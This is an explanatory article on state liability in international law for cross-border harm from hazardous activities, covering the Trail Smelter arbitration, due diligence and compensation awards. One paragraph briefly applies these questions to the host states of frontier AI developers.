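# State liability for harm that hazardous activities cause abroad

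## What it means for a state to owe for harm abroad

State liability for harm abroad is the question in international law of whether a government owes anything to people in another country when an activity in its own country injures them. The question arises with chemical works, oil tankers and nuclear power stations. These are lawful, private companies run many of them, and the countries that permit them mostly want them to continue. States have settled the question by treaty for only a few industries.

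Suppose a private company runs a chemical plant three kilometres from a border. A valve fails, and a cloud of gas drifts into a town on the other side. Thirty people die, hundreds need hospital treatment, and farmers lose a year's harvest. The losses come to $500 million, but the company, even with all its insurance, can pay only $200 million. Lawyers call the country with the plant the state of origin.

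What the townspeople get depends on four questions that are easy to confuse: whether anyone broke a rule, who caused the damage, who must pay first, and who covers the other $300 million.

A government may break an international rule by licensing a plant, even if the plant holds every licence that national law requires. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). (The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law.) Causation is a separate question. If two plants upwind of a town both leak on the same night, the town may be unable to prove which one did the damage. Many legal systems then let victims claim the full amount from either, as the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation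 of loss* (2006) note.

The operator, meaning whoever commands or controls the activity when the damaging incident occurs, usually pays first. Directing all claims to one party, known as channelling, spares victims from guessing whom to sue. Under the 2006 principles, which do not bind states, the state of origin should ensure that more money is available if the operator's payment falls short, but it does not necessarily have to provide that money itself.

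### Responsibility and liability

State responsibility is the duty of a state to repair the consequences of its own breach of international law. According to the International Law Commission, it arises when conduct attributable to a state breaches an obligation that binds that state. Damage is not generally required, so a state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law and then doesn't is in breach even if no other state suffers a loss. The state generally need not have intended harm either. It can also be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

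The valve failure was the company's doing, not an act of the state. The government may have done wrong by licensing the plant without asking who lived across the border, or by ignoring its own inspectors. Under customary law, every state has a duty to prevent, which requires it to try with due diligence to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm abroad. If the government took that care and the valve failed anyway, it has not breached the duty. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the Commission's work on the subject from 1997 to 2006, concludes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that harm that occurs despite due diligence gives rise to no state responsibility. The thirty families would then have no claim on the state under this body of law, however badly they have suffered.

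International liability is a duty to compensate for harm caused by an activity that international law does not prohibit. It requires damage and a causal link, but no breach of a rule. The International Law Commission took it up as a separate topic in 1978, and Taylor, in *International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, reads the project as partly an attempt to remedy the problems of a law built on wrongful acts. The boldest version is the draft in the Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996). Under that draft, liability arises from the significant harm itself, and a state that cannot agree with its neighbours on precautions may go ahead with the activity "at its own risk". The Commission sent the draft to governments for comment without committing itself to it.

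The label also changes what the neighbour can demand. A state that has committed a wrong must stop it and make full reparation. In the Chorzów Factory case, in the 1920s, the Permanent Court of International Justice described this as wiping out all the consequences of the illegal act. On the figures above, that means $500 million. If the state is instead liable for a lawful activity, the plant may keep operating and compensation need only be "adequate". Under the International Law Commission's 2006 commentary, compensation can be adequate without being full, so long as it is neither arbitrary nor grossly disproportionate to the damage.

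The idea that the state itself should be liable for such harm met resistance. Julio Barboza, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur (the member who drafts its texts on a topic) from 1985 to 1996, at first relied on strict liability of the state of origin. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. According to Pemmaraju, Barboza then proposed that the operator should be liable without fault and the state only for failing to exercise due diligence. By 2006 the Commission could find state liability accepted in treaty practice essentially only for activities in outer space.

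The two bodies of law overlap. If a treaty obliges a state to pay for harm from a lawful activity and the state refuses, the refusal is a breach that makes the state responsible. A government can also breach its duty to prevent harm by failing to supervise a plant, even if the plant is lawful. These overlaps give some reason to doubt that lawyers need two categories. Boyle (1990) raises that doubt in the subtitle of *State Responsibility and International Liability for Injurious Consequences* ("A necessary distinction?") and calls the topic difficult and controversial. The distinction matters in practice to the town because it determines whether anyone must show that a foreign government was careless.

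### Fault-based, strict and absolute liability

Whether the claim is against a company or a state, the law must set out what the victims have to prove and which defences the defendant may raise.

Under fault-based liability, the claimants must prove that the defendant was careless or meant harm. If the valve had a hidden flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, the town bears its own loss. Even if the company was careless, the proof is in its own maintenance records. The International Law Commission thought it unjust to put that burden on claimants when the industry closely guards its knowledge of complex technology.

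Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but usually leaves some defences. The standard defences are war, an exceptional and irresistible natural event, compliance with a compulsory order from the injured state's authorities, and deliberate wrongdoing by a third party. The operator can rely on them only if it took all appropriate measures. Absolute liability allows almost no defences. India's Supreme Court took this kind of position in *M. C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), a case about a leak of oleum, a highly corrosive form of sulphuric acid. The court refused to let a hazardous enterprise plead that the damage was unforeseeable or that its use of the land was natural.

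Here is the same leak with four different causes:

| Why the gas escaped | Fault-based liability | Strict liability | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped an inspection | Pays, if the victims can prove it | Pays | Pays |
| The valve had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would find | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| An exceptional earthquake broke a well-built tank | Does not pay | Usually does not pay | Pays |
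| A saboteur got past good security | Does not pay | Usually does not pay | Pays |

The main argument for the stricter standards, towards the right of the table, is that someone who creates a high risk for profit should bear the cost when it goes wrong. Another is that the prospect of paying makes operators more careful, though the International Law Commission warned that this assumption may not always hold. Under every standard, victims must still prove that the plant's gas caused their injuries. Courts in different countries apply different tests of causation, in what the Commission called a "highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law".

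### Who can claim, and where

The townspeople can sue the company, which has no immunity because it is a private firm. But litigation can be slow. The case over the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years.

Suing the foreign government is much harder, because customary law usually bars one state's courts from hearing claims against another state. The International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) shows the strength of this rule, known as state immunity. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany over massacres and forced labour in 1943–45. Germany did not contest that the acts were illegal, but the International Court held that it was immune regardless of how grave the crimes were.

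Immunity has exceptions, but they apply poorly to the gas cloud. A United Nations convention lifts immunity in claims for death, injury or damage to tangible property if the act occurred at least partly in the country where the victims sue and the person who committed it was there at the time. The officials who neglected the plant were in their own capital, so they don't meet the second condition. National statutes vary, and the court left open whether customary law contains a wider exception for injuries. The other main exception covers commercial activity. A 1991 United Nations report traces how courts in many countries stopped granting immunity to states that act as merchants. Under the United States' 1976 statute, a foreign state can lose immunity even for an act abroad if the act was connected with its commercial activity and had a direct effect in the United States. A government that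 owned the plant and sold its chemicals would therefore be more exposed to lawsuits than one that only licensed it.

The town's national government can take up the matter instead. It can claim for its own losses, such as the cost of the clean-up, and for its people through diplomatic protection. The *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) define this as one state invoking another's responsibility, by diplomacy or other peaceful means, for an injury to a national. The injury must result from an internationally wrongful act, so if the state of origin was diligent, the town's government needs another legal basis, such as a treaty on liability.

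Traditionally, the claim belongs to the victims' government, not to the victims. A United Nations report on diplomatic protection quotes an old judicial formula that a state taking up its national's case "is in reality asserting its own right". Critics object that the rules consistently follow the individual, since the injured person must keep the same nationality and damages depend on that person's loss. The report responds by separating the broken rule, which may well protect the individual, from the rules about enforcing it, which give the claim to the state. On that view, a government may drop its citizens' claims.

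The rule on local remedies is a further hurdle. Under a United Nations draft, a state may not bring a claim for an injured national until that person has exhausted local legal remedies. The jurist Jiménez de Aréchaga, quoted in another United Nations report, explains the rule as respect for the sovereignty and courts of the accused state. *Diallo and the Draft Articles* describes a case in which Guinea sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo over its treatment of a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Diallo, and the Congo disputed both Guinea's standing and whether Diallo had exhausted local remedies. The rule has an exception for victims with no relevant connection to the state they accuse, which helps people who merely live downwind.

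Even then the government needs a court, and an international court can hear a case only if both states have consented. In the dispute between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction because both states had joined a European treaty on settling disputes, which excluded facts from before it took effect between them in 1961. Germany could therefore complain of Italian judgments from 2004 onwards, but the court dismissed Italy's counter-claim for reparation to Italian wartime victims as outside its jurisdiction. States and their lawyers have tried to keep the freedom to refuse consent. During the drafting of rules on preventing cross-border harm, Pemmaraju reports, many members of the Commission opposed any compulsory settlement of disputes, and members generally agreed only on compulsory fact-finding.

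### Legal and moral debts

Even if the town has no court left to turn to, the state of origin may still owe the townspeople something. A legal debt exists because a legal rule imposes it, while a moral debt rests on reasons of fairness and can exist without such a rule. A legal debt can also exist without a moral one, since a blameless company may owe millions under strict liability.

Arguments from fairness appear throughout the legal drafts. The International Law Commission's working group started from the principle that the victim should not have to bear the entire loss. Its list of factors for negotiating compensation included how far the state of origin benefits from the activity and how far the affected state shares in the benefit. If a plant paid taxes to the state of origin for twenty years while the neighbouring state got only the risk, that is at least the beginning of a case for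 making the state of origin pay. But the case is incomplete, because the principle that victims should not bear a loss alone does not settle who should share it with them. The company, its customers and the victims' own government are also candidates.

Governments sometimes make ex gratia payments, meaning they pay without accepting any legal duty to do so. Such a payment may discharge a moral debt, or it may be charity or a way to maintain good relations. The difference matters to the recipients, who have grounds to complain that the sum is too small if the government owes it to them, but not if it is a gift, since a donor chooses the amount.

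In the example so far, the gas has escaped and the money is compensation for the harm it did. The town might also ask for payment for the years its people lived beside a danger they had not chosen. They could ask for this even if the valve had never failed. The 2006 principles cover only damage that has occurred, so they offer the town nothing for those years. Whether a state can owe money for danger alone matters most where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

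The same questions arise for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The host state is the state where such a company is based and directs its work. If one of these models contributes to deaths in a country that had no say in its development, does the host state owe the victims compensation in any case, or only if it failed in its duty to prevent the harm? Does it owe foreign populations anything for endangering them, before any harm occurs? If so, on what ground, how much, and should the developers or the host state's taxpayers pay?

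## The Trail Smelter arbitration

The closest real case to the gas cloud is a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border. An arbitral tribunal, a panel that two states set up to decide one dispute, ruled on it in 1938 and 1941. Lawyers still start from this case when they argue that a state must answer for pollution that crosses its borders, though it supports less of that argument than one would expect from its fame.

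### From a farmer's complaint to a treaty

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, a private firm, smelted lead and zinc in a gorge of the Columbia River. According to the two awards, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1952), the company raised two stacks to 409 feet in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased its output. The plant emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 in 1930, and each ton of sulphur makes about two tons of sulphur dioxide. The gas travelled down the valley into Stevens County, Washington, a thinly settled area that produced hay, grain, cattle and timber. The United States argued that the taller stacks had spread the damage over a wider area, which Canada denied.

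A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. *The Trail Smelter Case* (Murray, 1972) adds that the company offered to buy the affected farms, but Washington's law barred foreign companies from owning land. In 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the private payments stopped.

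McCaffrey (2006), in *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, wonders why national courts could not have resolved what was essentially a quarrel between a smelter and some landowners. An American smelter a few miles away at Northport, which closed in 1921, had been sued in the county courts and had bought the right to send smoke over the land of fifty owners. In early 1933, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Canada (Boal)*, Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote that landowners in British Columbia had, as he understood it, obtained compensation from Canadian courts, while the Americans downwind of Trail had no similar remedy.

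The two governments had by then already referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, a standing body of Americans and Canadians that investigates disputes along the border. Its report, *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), recommended $350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932, to be held in trust for the people who had suffered it. The commission rejected the county's claim for lost taxes and the Northport merchants' claim for lost trade as "too remote and indefinite". The report was only advisory. According to Murray, the claimants had asked for almost three times as much, and the United States refused the $350,000.

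The company then told Ottawa that the American refusal had closed the matter. President Roosevelt wrote to the Canadian prime minister, R. B. Bennett, in October 1934. According to *The Under Secretary of State (Phillips) to President Roosevelt*, Bennett reminded Roosevelt in his reply that any injury came from a corporation and not from the Canadian government. But six months later Bennett signed a treaty that made Canada answerable for it.

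Under this convention of April 1935, Canada promised to "cause to be paid" $350,000 for the damage before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would then answer four questions:

1. Had the smelter caused damage in Washington since 1 January 1932, and if so, what indemnity was due?
2. Should the smelter have to refrain from causing damage there in future, and to what extent?
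3. What operating rules, if any, should it follow?
4. What compensation should be paid on account of the second and third answers?

The tribunal was to apply American law on comparable disputes as well as international law, and to consider both governments' wish for a solution "just to all parties concerned". The four questions before it did not include whether Canada had broken international law.

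### How the tribunal measured the damage

The United States claimed $2.1 million, including interest, for damage since 1932 across more than 140,000 acres. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of the claim. Of this, $16,000 was for timberland and $62,000 for all other land.

| Loss claimed | Result | Tribunal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | Accepted | Lower yields had reduced the value of using the land |
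| Timber | Accepted in part | Fumes had killed or stunted trees, but so had fire, insects and logging |
| Acid soil | Accepted for one small area at the border | No proof elsewhere |
| Rusted metalwork | Nominal sums | Slight evidence of damage, none of its cost |
| Orchards | Refused | No proof of damage |
| Livestock | Refused | No proof of harm beyond poorer feed, which the crop award already covered |
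| Property in the town of Northport | Refused | No proof of damage, and no facts from which to price it |
| Lost business | Refused | Too indirect, remote and uncertain |
| Violation of sovereignty | Refused | The claim consisted of investigation costs, which the convention did not cover |
| Interest on the $350,000 | Refused | Canada had paid within the agreed time |

The tribunal's broadest limit on compensation was its refusal to compensate businesses. American counsel argued that shopkeepers had lost trade because the fumes had impoverished their customers. The tribunal answered that such a loss, even if proved, was too remote to support an award. That rule excludes much of what a town loses when its main livelihood fails. The tribunal also put no monetary value on harm to people, since the United States claimed nothing for damage to health, although residents had complained of it.

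The evidence was poor, and the experts contradicted each other on almost everything. Witnesses for the United States mostly blamed sulphur dioxide for the dying trees, while Canada's mostly blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. Both sides believed that surface winds carried the gas. The tribunal rejected this theory because automatic recorders showed fumes arriving almost simultaneously at points many miles apart. It concluded that the gas drifted down the valley at a higher altitude and sank when the morning sun warmed the ground.

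To estimate the loss, the tribunal applied a rule from a 1931 decision of the United States Supreme Court. Under that rule, a wrongdoer should still have to pay when the wrong itself makes the exact amount of damage impossible to determine. The amount can rest on a reasonable inference from the evidence, but not on a guess. The tribunal therefore compared crop yields inside and outside the affected area and estimated how much land farmers would have sown without the fumes. Nobody had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, so the tribunal used a survey from 1927–28 and adjusted it for what fire, fumes and insects had destroyed since.

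The tribunal applied this leniency to the amount of a loss and much less to its existence or cause. The claims of Northport's property owners failed because they had not proved any damage. The tribunal also refused to award damages for seedlings that might have grown in 1932 from trees killed the year before, because it considered that loss too speculative.

The United States also complained that the smelter was dumping slag into the Columbia River, but it produced no evidence on which the tribunal could make a finding. The issue returned in a national court in 2004, when two Colville tribal leaders sued the smelter's owner over decades of metals pollution, according to NWPB's *U.S. Appeals Court Rules On Long-Running Columbia River Pollution Case*.

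### The principle of 1941

The tribunal put off its remaining answers for three years while two scientists tested ways to control the fumes. The case became famous for a sentence in the final award of March 1941, which declared that international law forbids a state to "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to the people or property there. The rule applies only when the case is of serious consequence and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

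The word "permit" extends the rule to the conduct of private companies. Canada had not run the smelter, but the tribunal held it responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and said it had to make that conduct comply with its international obligations. The sentence refers only to "fumes", so applying it to rivers, radiation or software requires an argument by analogy.

The tribunal argued by analogy because it knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. It turned to United States Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, reasoning that they were a fair guide where international law had no contrary rule. Both conditions come from cases in which the Supreme Court refused to intervene. When Missouri tried to stop Illinois from polluting a shared river system, the court required a case "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and noted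 that Missouri followed the same practice. When New York tried to stop a New Jersey sewage plan, the experts disagreed about its effects and the court found the evidence insufficient. Georgia succeeded against two smelters in Tennessee, but the order the court eventually issued against one of them required only a material reduction in the probability of damage.

In those cases one state was asking a court to control what happened in another, which is a good reason for caution. The case for demanding the same degree of proof is weaker when someone only wants money for a ruined crop, and in 1938 the tribunal had accepted estimates of crop losses. The tribunal also did not say how much harm counts as serious. Its order to the company set a lower threshold, because the smelter had to avoid any fume damage for which American courts would award compensation between private individuals, and that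 could include a modest loss of hay.

The tribunal did not treat every danger as a wrong. It cited a Swiss case in which the canton of Solothurn complained that a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau endangered its territory. The Swiss court stopped the shooting, then allowed it again after planned improvements, and said a demand to abolish all danger went too far.

### A founding rule or a negotiated settlement

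Many lawyers read the 1941 sentence as the foundation of the law on cross-border pollution, and later courts have developed the duty to prevent harm from the same idea. *Pollution by Analogy* (2006) notes that the American Law Institute, a body that publishes influential summaries of the law, cited Trail Smelter as its only precedent for holding one state liable to another for pollution. The essay objects that relying so heavily on one case leads lawyers to overstate it, and that the arbitration did not hold Canada liable for polluting American air.

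The order of events supports the objection, because Canada paid nothing on the basis of the principle. The treaty had fixed the $350,000 before the tribunal existed. The tribunal awarded the $78,000 in answer to a question about damage, and expressly declined to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty under international law apart from the convention. By the time it announced its principle, it had found no proof of any damage since October 1937, and it rejected a further claim of $34,807.

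The diplomatic record also suggests bargaining. In 1928 Canadian officials wondered whether the boundary treaty of 1909 covered disputes between private persons, according to *The Minister in Canada (Phillips) to the Secretary of State*. The governments later negotiated the questions that the tribunal would answer. Bennett accepted a draft on condition of small changes to the second and third questions, and both changes appear in the final treaty.

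Both Canada and the United States had smelters. According to the award printed by Trans-Lex, an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so the two governments had an equal interest in fair payment for proven damage and in the rejection of unproven claims. Neither wanted a rule that would close its own industry. This shared interest made agreement easier, but it would be missing where one country runs all the dangerous plants and the other is only downwind.

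The Trail Smelter award is fairly good authority that a state must restrain a private company that does serious damage across a border. The tribunal said that Canada had a duty to control the smelter's conduct even apart from the convention, and Canada had not questioned the general principle that a state must protect others from injurious acts by private persons within its jurisdiction. The lack of dispute makes the award a weaker precedent on this point, but it is decent evidence of what the two governments took the law to be. The award is weak authority that a state must pay for such damage if it has signed no treaty like the convention. The tribunal did not ask whether Canada had supervised the smelter carefully, so the award does not show whether a careful government would have avoided liability.

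### Who paid, and who would pay for later damage

Canada paid both sums, $428,000 in all, to the United States government. It is less clear whether Canadian taxpayers ultimately bore the cost. In 1934 the company's officers still offered to pay the $350,000 if they could be sure that nobody would trouble them about the fumes again, but neither the awards nor Murray's history records that the company ever reimbursed Canada.

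The company did pay the far larger cost of prevention. By Murray's account, it had spent almost $20 million before the end of the Second World War on plants that turned the waste gas into fertiliser and other products. In 1955 those products earned it a net profit of just under $33 million. The company had resisted this change for years, though nobody in 1931 could have relied on it being so profitable.

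The tribunal set hourly limits on the smelter's future sulphur emissions, which varied with the season, wind and turbulence. If a recorder between the smelter and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for forty minutes in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them altogether if the air was too still to disperse the gas. The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever readings passed a set level, which would have spared farmers from proving any loss. The tribunal refused because it thought the scheme would unduly hamper the smelter.

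The 1941 award did provide for liability without fault. An indemnity would be due for any later damage, whether or not the smelter had followed the operating rules. The International Joint Commission had made a similar suggestion in 1931, when it said that the company should pay for damage "howsoever caused", even by freak weather. But the award did not specify whether Canada or the company would pay, and the money was due only if the two governments first agreed on how to handle the claims. If fumes had ruined a farmer's hay in 1942 while the smelter was following the rules, the farmer would have had to wait for that agreement, which neither government was bound to make.

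## Due diligence and the duty to prevent cross-border harm

In 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal announced a rule that covered only fumes. Over the next eight decades, courts, governments and the International Law Commission widened it into a general duty to prevent significant harm abroad and spelled out the care a state must take to fulfil it.

### From minefields to the climate

The International Court of Justice traces this history in its opinion on climate change, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of States* (2025). In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which followed Trail Smelter and concerned mines in Albanian waters, the court held that no state may knowingly let its territory be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". That wording covers far more than pollution. It also makes the state's knowledge relevant,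 a factor the 1941 Trail Smelter sentence did not mention.

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm adopted a declaration on the environment. Its Principle 21 recognises each state's right to exploit its own resources, but makes the state responsible for ensuring that activities within its "jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment elsewhere. This extended the duty to prevent harm to cover activities outside a state's territory, such as those of ships that fly its flag, and damage to places that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The declaration was not a treaty, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice accepted the general obligation as part of international law.

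Read literally, Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration requires states to ensure that no damage occurs. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) instead set out a duty of care. The state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, so the threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" required by the 1941 Trail Smelter award. The articles cover both probable harm of moderate size and improbable disasters. They are not a treaty in force, but international courts have since relied on the Commission's commentary.

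In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on their border river, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law obliges a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It added that a state has not been diligent if it fails to assess the cross-border effects of a risky industrial project. The court left the content of the assessment largely to each state.

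In the 2025 proceedings, some governments argued that the duty applied only when harm passed directly from one country to another. The court disagreed and applied it to the climate, where damage results from the combined emissions of many states. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that such opinions are not binding, though they often clarify law that is. Customary law also applies to states outside the treaties. Foster gives the example of the United States, which is still bound by customary law even after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement on climate change.

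### What a careful government does

The International Law Commission described the necessary steps. In the example of the chemical plant near the border, the government must require the company to obtain a permit before building, and a new one before any major change, such as extra production capacity. The government must base its decision on an assessment of the harm that the plant could do to people, property and the environment across the border. The company may write this assessment, but the government is expected to have an authority evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

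If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify its neighbour and send the technical information behind the finding. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before making its decision. Either government can ask for consultations to look for safety measures that both can accept. They weigh the danger and the means of reducing it against the plant's social and economic value.

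The neighbour has no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still permit the plant, provided it takes the neighbour's interests into account. The Commission reasoned that these activities are lawful and usually important to the economy of the state of origin, and that a neighbour with a veto could block them by refusing to negotiate in good faith.

Once the plant is running, the government must monitor it. If the company violates its permit, the government must act, and withdraw the permit if necessary. The court held in Pulp Mills that diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules, so a good safety law does not satisfy the duty if inspectors never visit the plant. The duty continues as circumstances change. An earthquake can make a safe reservoir dangerous, and new research can reveal a weakness in trusted materials. The company should pay to make its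 plant safe, while the state pays for its own inspectors and administration.

A state is not responsible for dangers that nobody could have foreseen. But it cannot plead ignorance of a risk that a properly informed observer would have noticed, and it has to look for hazardous activities on its territory. In its advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that a state also fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The International Court of Justice adopted this position in 2025.

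### How much care is enough

One of the oldest disputes over due diligence concerns the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. In the arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that it should be proportionate to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seems to have preferred the American definition. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend insufficient laws. A government therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that it enforced its existing laws.

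The required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. For activities that could cause a disaster, the Commission expects much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. In the deep-sea opinion, ITLOS likewise said that exploration for mining needs more care than prospecting, and extraction needs more than exploration.

The standard also depends on a state's resources and what it is able to know. A country with a developed economy and strong institutions must do more than a poor one. In its 2025 opinion, the court accepts that a state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take a preventive measure. But limited resources do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state from the duty, and the demands on it grow as it becomes richer.

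Lower standards for poorer states could encourage companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries there to avoid stricter rules. This is a risk in mining the international seabed, which a company may do only if a state sponsors it. To prevent such sponsorship "of convenience", ITLOS held that the general duties apply equally to all sponsoring states, although the precautions required of a developed state may be stricter. This limit is sensible because the companies that would exploit weaker rules are not poor. However, the tribunal based it on the text of the seabed rules, and it is unclear whether it also applies to hazardous industries on land.

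The International Court of Justice described the standard of due diligence for climate change as "stringent". The diligence required normally depends on the state's circumstances, but the court considered the danger of climate change so well established that it could also set a demanding general standard for all states, adjusted for their different means. States must show heightened vigilance because the risks grow with every increment of warming. Foster explains that under the Paris Agreement this means each country must do its utmost to ensure that its climate plan reflects its "highest possible ambition".

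Even stringent diligence is a standard of conduct. The court said that a state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power, not simply because it fails to achieve the desired result.

### Why a state answers for failing to regulate a company

In the climate proceedings, some governments argued that they could not be responsible for private companies' emissions because a company's acts are not acts of the state. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, the court replied that whether companies' acts count as the state's is not at issue when the complaint is about regulation. Parliaments, ministries and regulators are part of the state, so their failure to limit companies' emissions is the state's own conduct and can breach the duty to prevent harm. Granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies can also breach that duty. Foster calls the obligation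 to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread".

Failure to exercise due diligence is a narrower basis for liability than the one in Trail Smelter, where the tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. It also allows a government to argue that it supervised the company properly, a defence that Canada never needed to raise.

ITLOS had taken a similar middle course in 2011. It considered it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let the state disclaim private conduct altogether. The seabed treaty binds states but does not directly bind mining companies, and only a state can turn its requirements into national law that companies must obey. The International Law Commission similarly concluded that a government need not help run a private plant in a hazardous industry on land, but must set the rules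 and apply them.

Governments have occasionally admitted failing to exercise due diligence. In 1986, pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz contaminated the Rhine, which flows from Switzerland into Germany. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not prevented the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry.

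Without an admission, the injured state usually has to prove its case. If a chemical plant pollutes a town across the border, much of the proof would be in the files of the government where the plant operates: inspection reports, warnings from engineers, and permits that officials renewed without checking. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) confirms that a court can relax the burden of proof when the accused state is better placed to establish the facts. The court does not have to do so, and the injured state must still show that the government was careless.

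### What Nicaragua paid Costa Rica

The same judgment is the court's first award for environmental damage, and it shows how little a successful claim may bring. In 2010 Nicaragua sent soldiers and other personnel into a small wetland that Costa Rica also claimed, and dug a channel there. It dug two more in 2013, after the court had ordered both countries to keep their personnel out. In 2015 the court ruled that the wetland belonged to Costa Rica, that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty, and that Nicaragua must pay for the material damage. The two governments did not agree on a sum within a year, so Costa Rica asked the court to set one.

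Both sides accepted that the digging had affected 6.19 hectares, but valued the damage differently. Costa Rica priced the timber and five other benefits of the wetland, including clean air and protection from natural hazards, over a recovery period of 50 years. It took most of the values from studies of similar ecosystems. Nicaragua started from the $309 per hectare that Costa Rica pays landowners each year to protect habitat. Over 20 to 30 years, the total came to no more than $34,987.

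The court used neither method exclusively, because international law does not prescribe one. It found damage to four of the six benefits and made an overall estimate, citing the Trail Smelter tribunal's view that a lack of exact evidence need not defeat a claim.

| Item | Costa Rica claimed | The court granted |
|---|---|---|
| Lost environmental benefits | $2.82 million | $120,000 |
| Restoration of the wetland | $58,000 | $2,700 |
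| Costs and expenses | $3.83 million | $236,000 |
| Interest before the judgment | $502,000 | $20,200 |
| Total | $7.21 million | $378,900 |

Costa Rica received about 5 per cent of its claim. Much of the reduction came from its claim for expenses. The court awarded compensation for some monitoring flights and satellite images, and for most of the cost of a dyke that Costa Rica had built to protect the wetland. It refused the ordinary salaries of officials and the cost of equipping two police stations, which were not meant to monitor Nicaragua's activities. It also ruled that compensation could not be punitive. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, Nicaragua told the court that it had paid in full in March 2018, before the deadline.

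The award is good authority that a state can owe money for damage to nature itself, even where nobody has lost anything they could sell. It is weaker authority on what a state would owe for careless regulation, because Nicaragua did the digging itself, on Costa Rican land, and the court did not have to decide whether Nicaragua had supervised a private company carefully enough. There are also few other awards to compare it with. According to a case note with the same title as the judgment, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, this was only the third time the court had awarded compensation of any kind.

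### When a diligent state owes nothing

Costa Rica had a claim because Nicaragua had broken the law. The families downwind of the chemical plant have no such claim if the state of origin took all the steps described above, even if the company cannot pay for the damage.

The result would be the same if the gas killed three thousand people instead of thirty. The scale of a possible disaster determines how much care a state must take beforehand, but a state that took that care does not become liable because the disaster was large. Even if the neighbour objected to the plant during the consultations, the 2001 articles allow the state of origin to proceed, and they omit the 1996 draft's condition that it does so "at its own risk". The articles leave the neighbour's other rights intact, but any right to compensation would have to come from outside them.

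There is a reasonable case for limiting state liability to failures of due diligence. Governments do not control every detail of hazardous operations, and a state that had to pay regardless of fault would in effect insure every dangerous business on its territory. The limit also gives states a reason to take care, since careful states avoid liability. But when harm occurs despite due care, the rule leaves the loss with the victims, who did not choose the risk and could not have reduced it.

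ITLOS addressed this gap in liability in its opinion on deep-sea mining. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a mining company must pay for the damage caused by its wrongful acts, and the state that sponsors it must ensure that victims can seek "prompt and adequate compensation" in its courts. But the convention expressly exempts the sponsoring state from liability for the company's failures if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for making the company comply. If the company then runs out of money, part of the damage goes uncompensated.

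The tribunal recognised the problem and suggested a trust fund to cover damage that would otherwise go uncompensated. Such a fund could pay victims without proof that a government was careless, but the suggestion did not oblige any state to contribute. Seabed mining has an international authority that could collect the money and run the fund, but there is no equivalent body for a town beside a foreign chemical plant.

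## Liability without fault for damage from space objects

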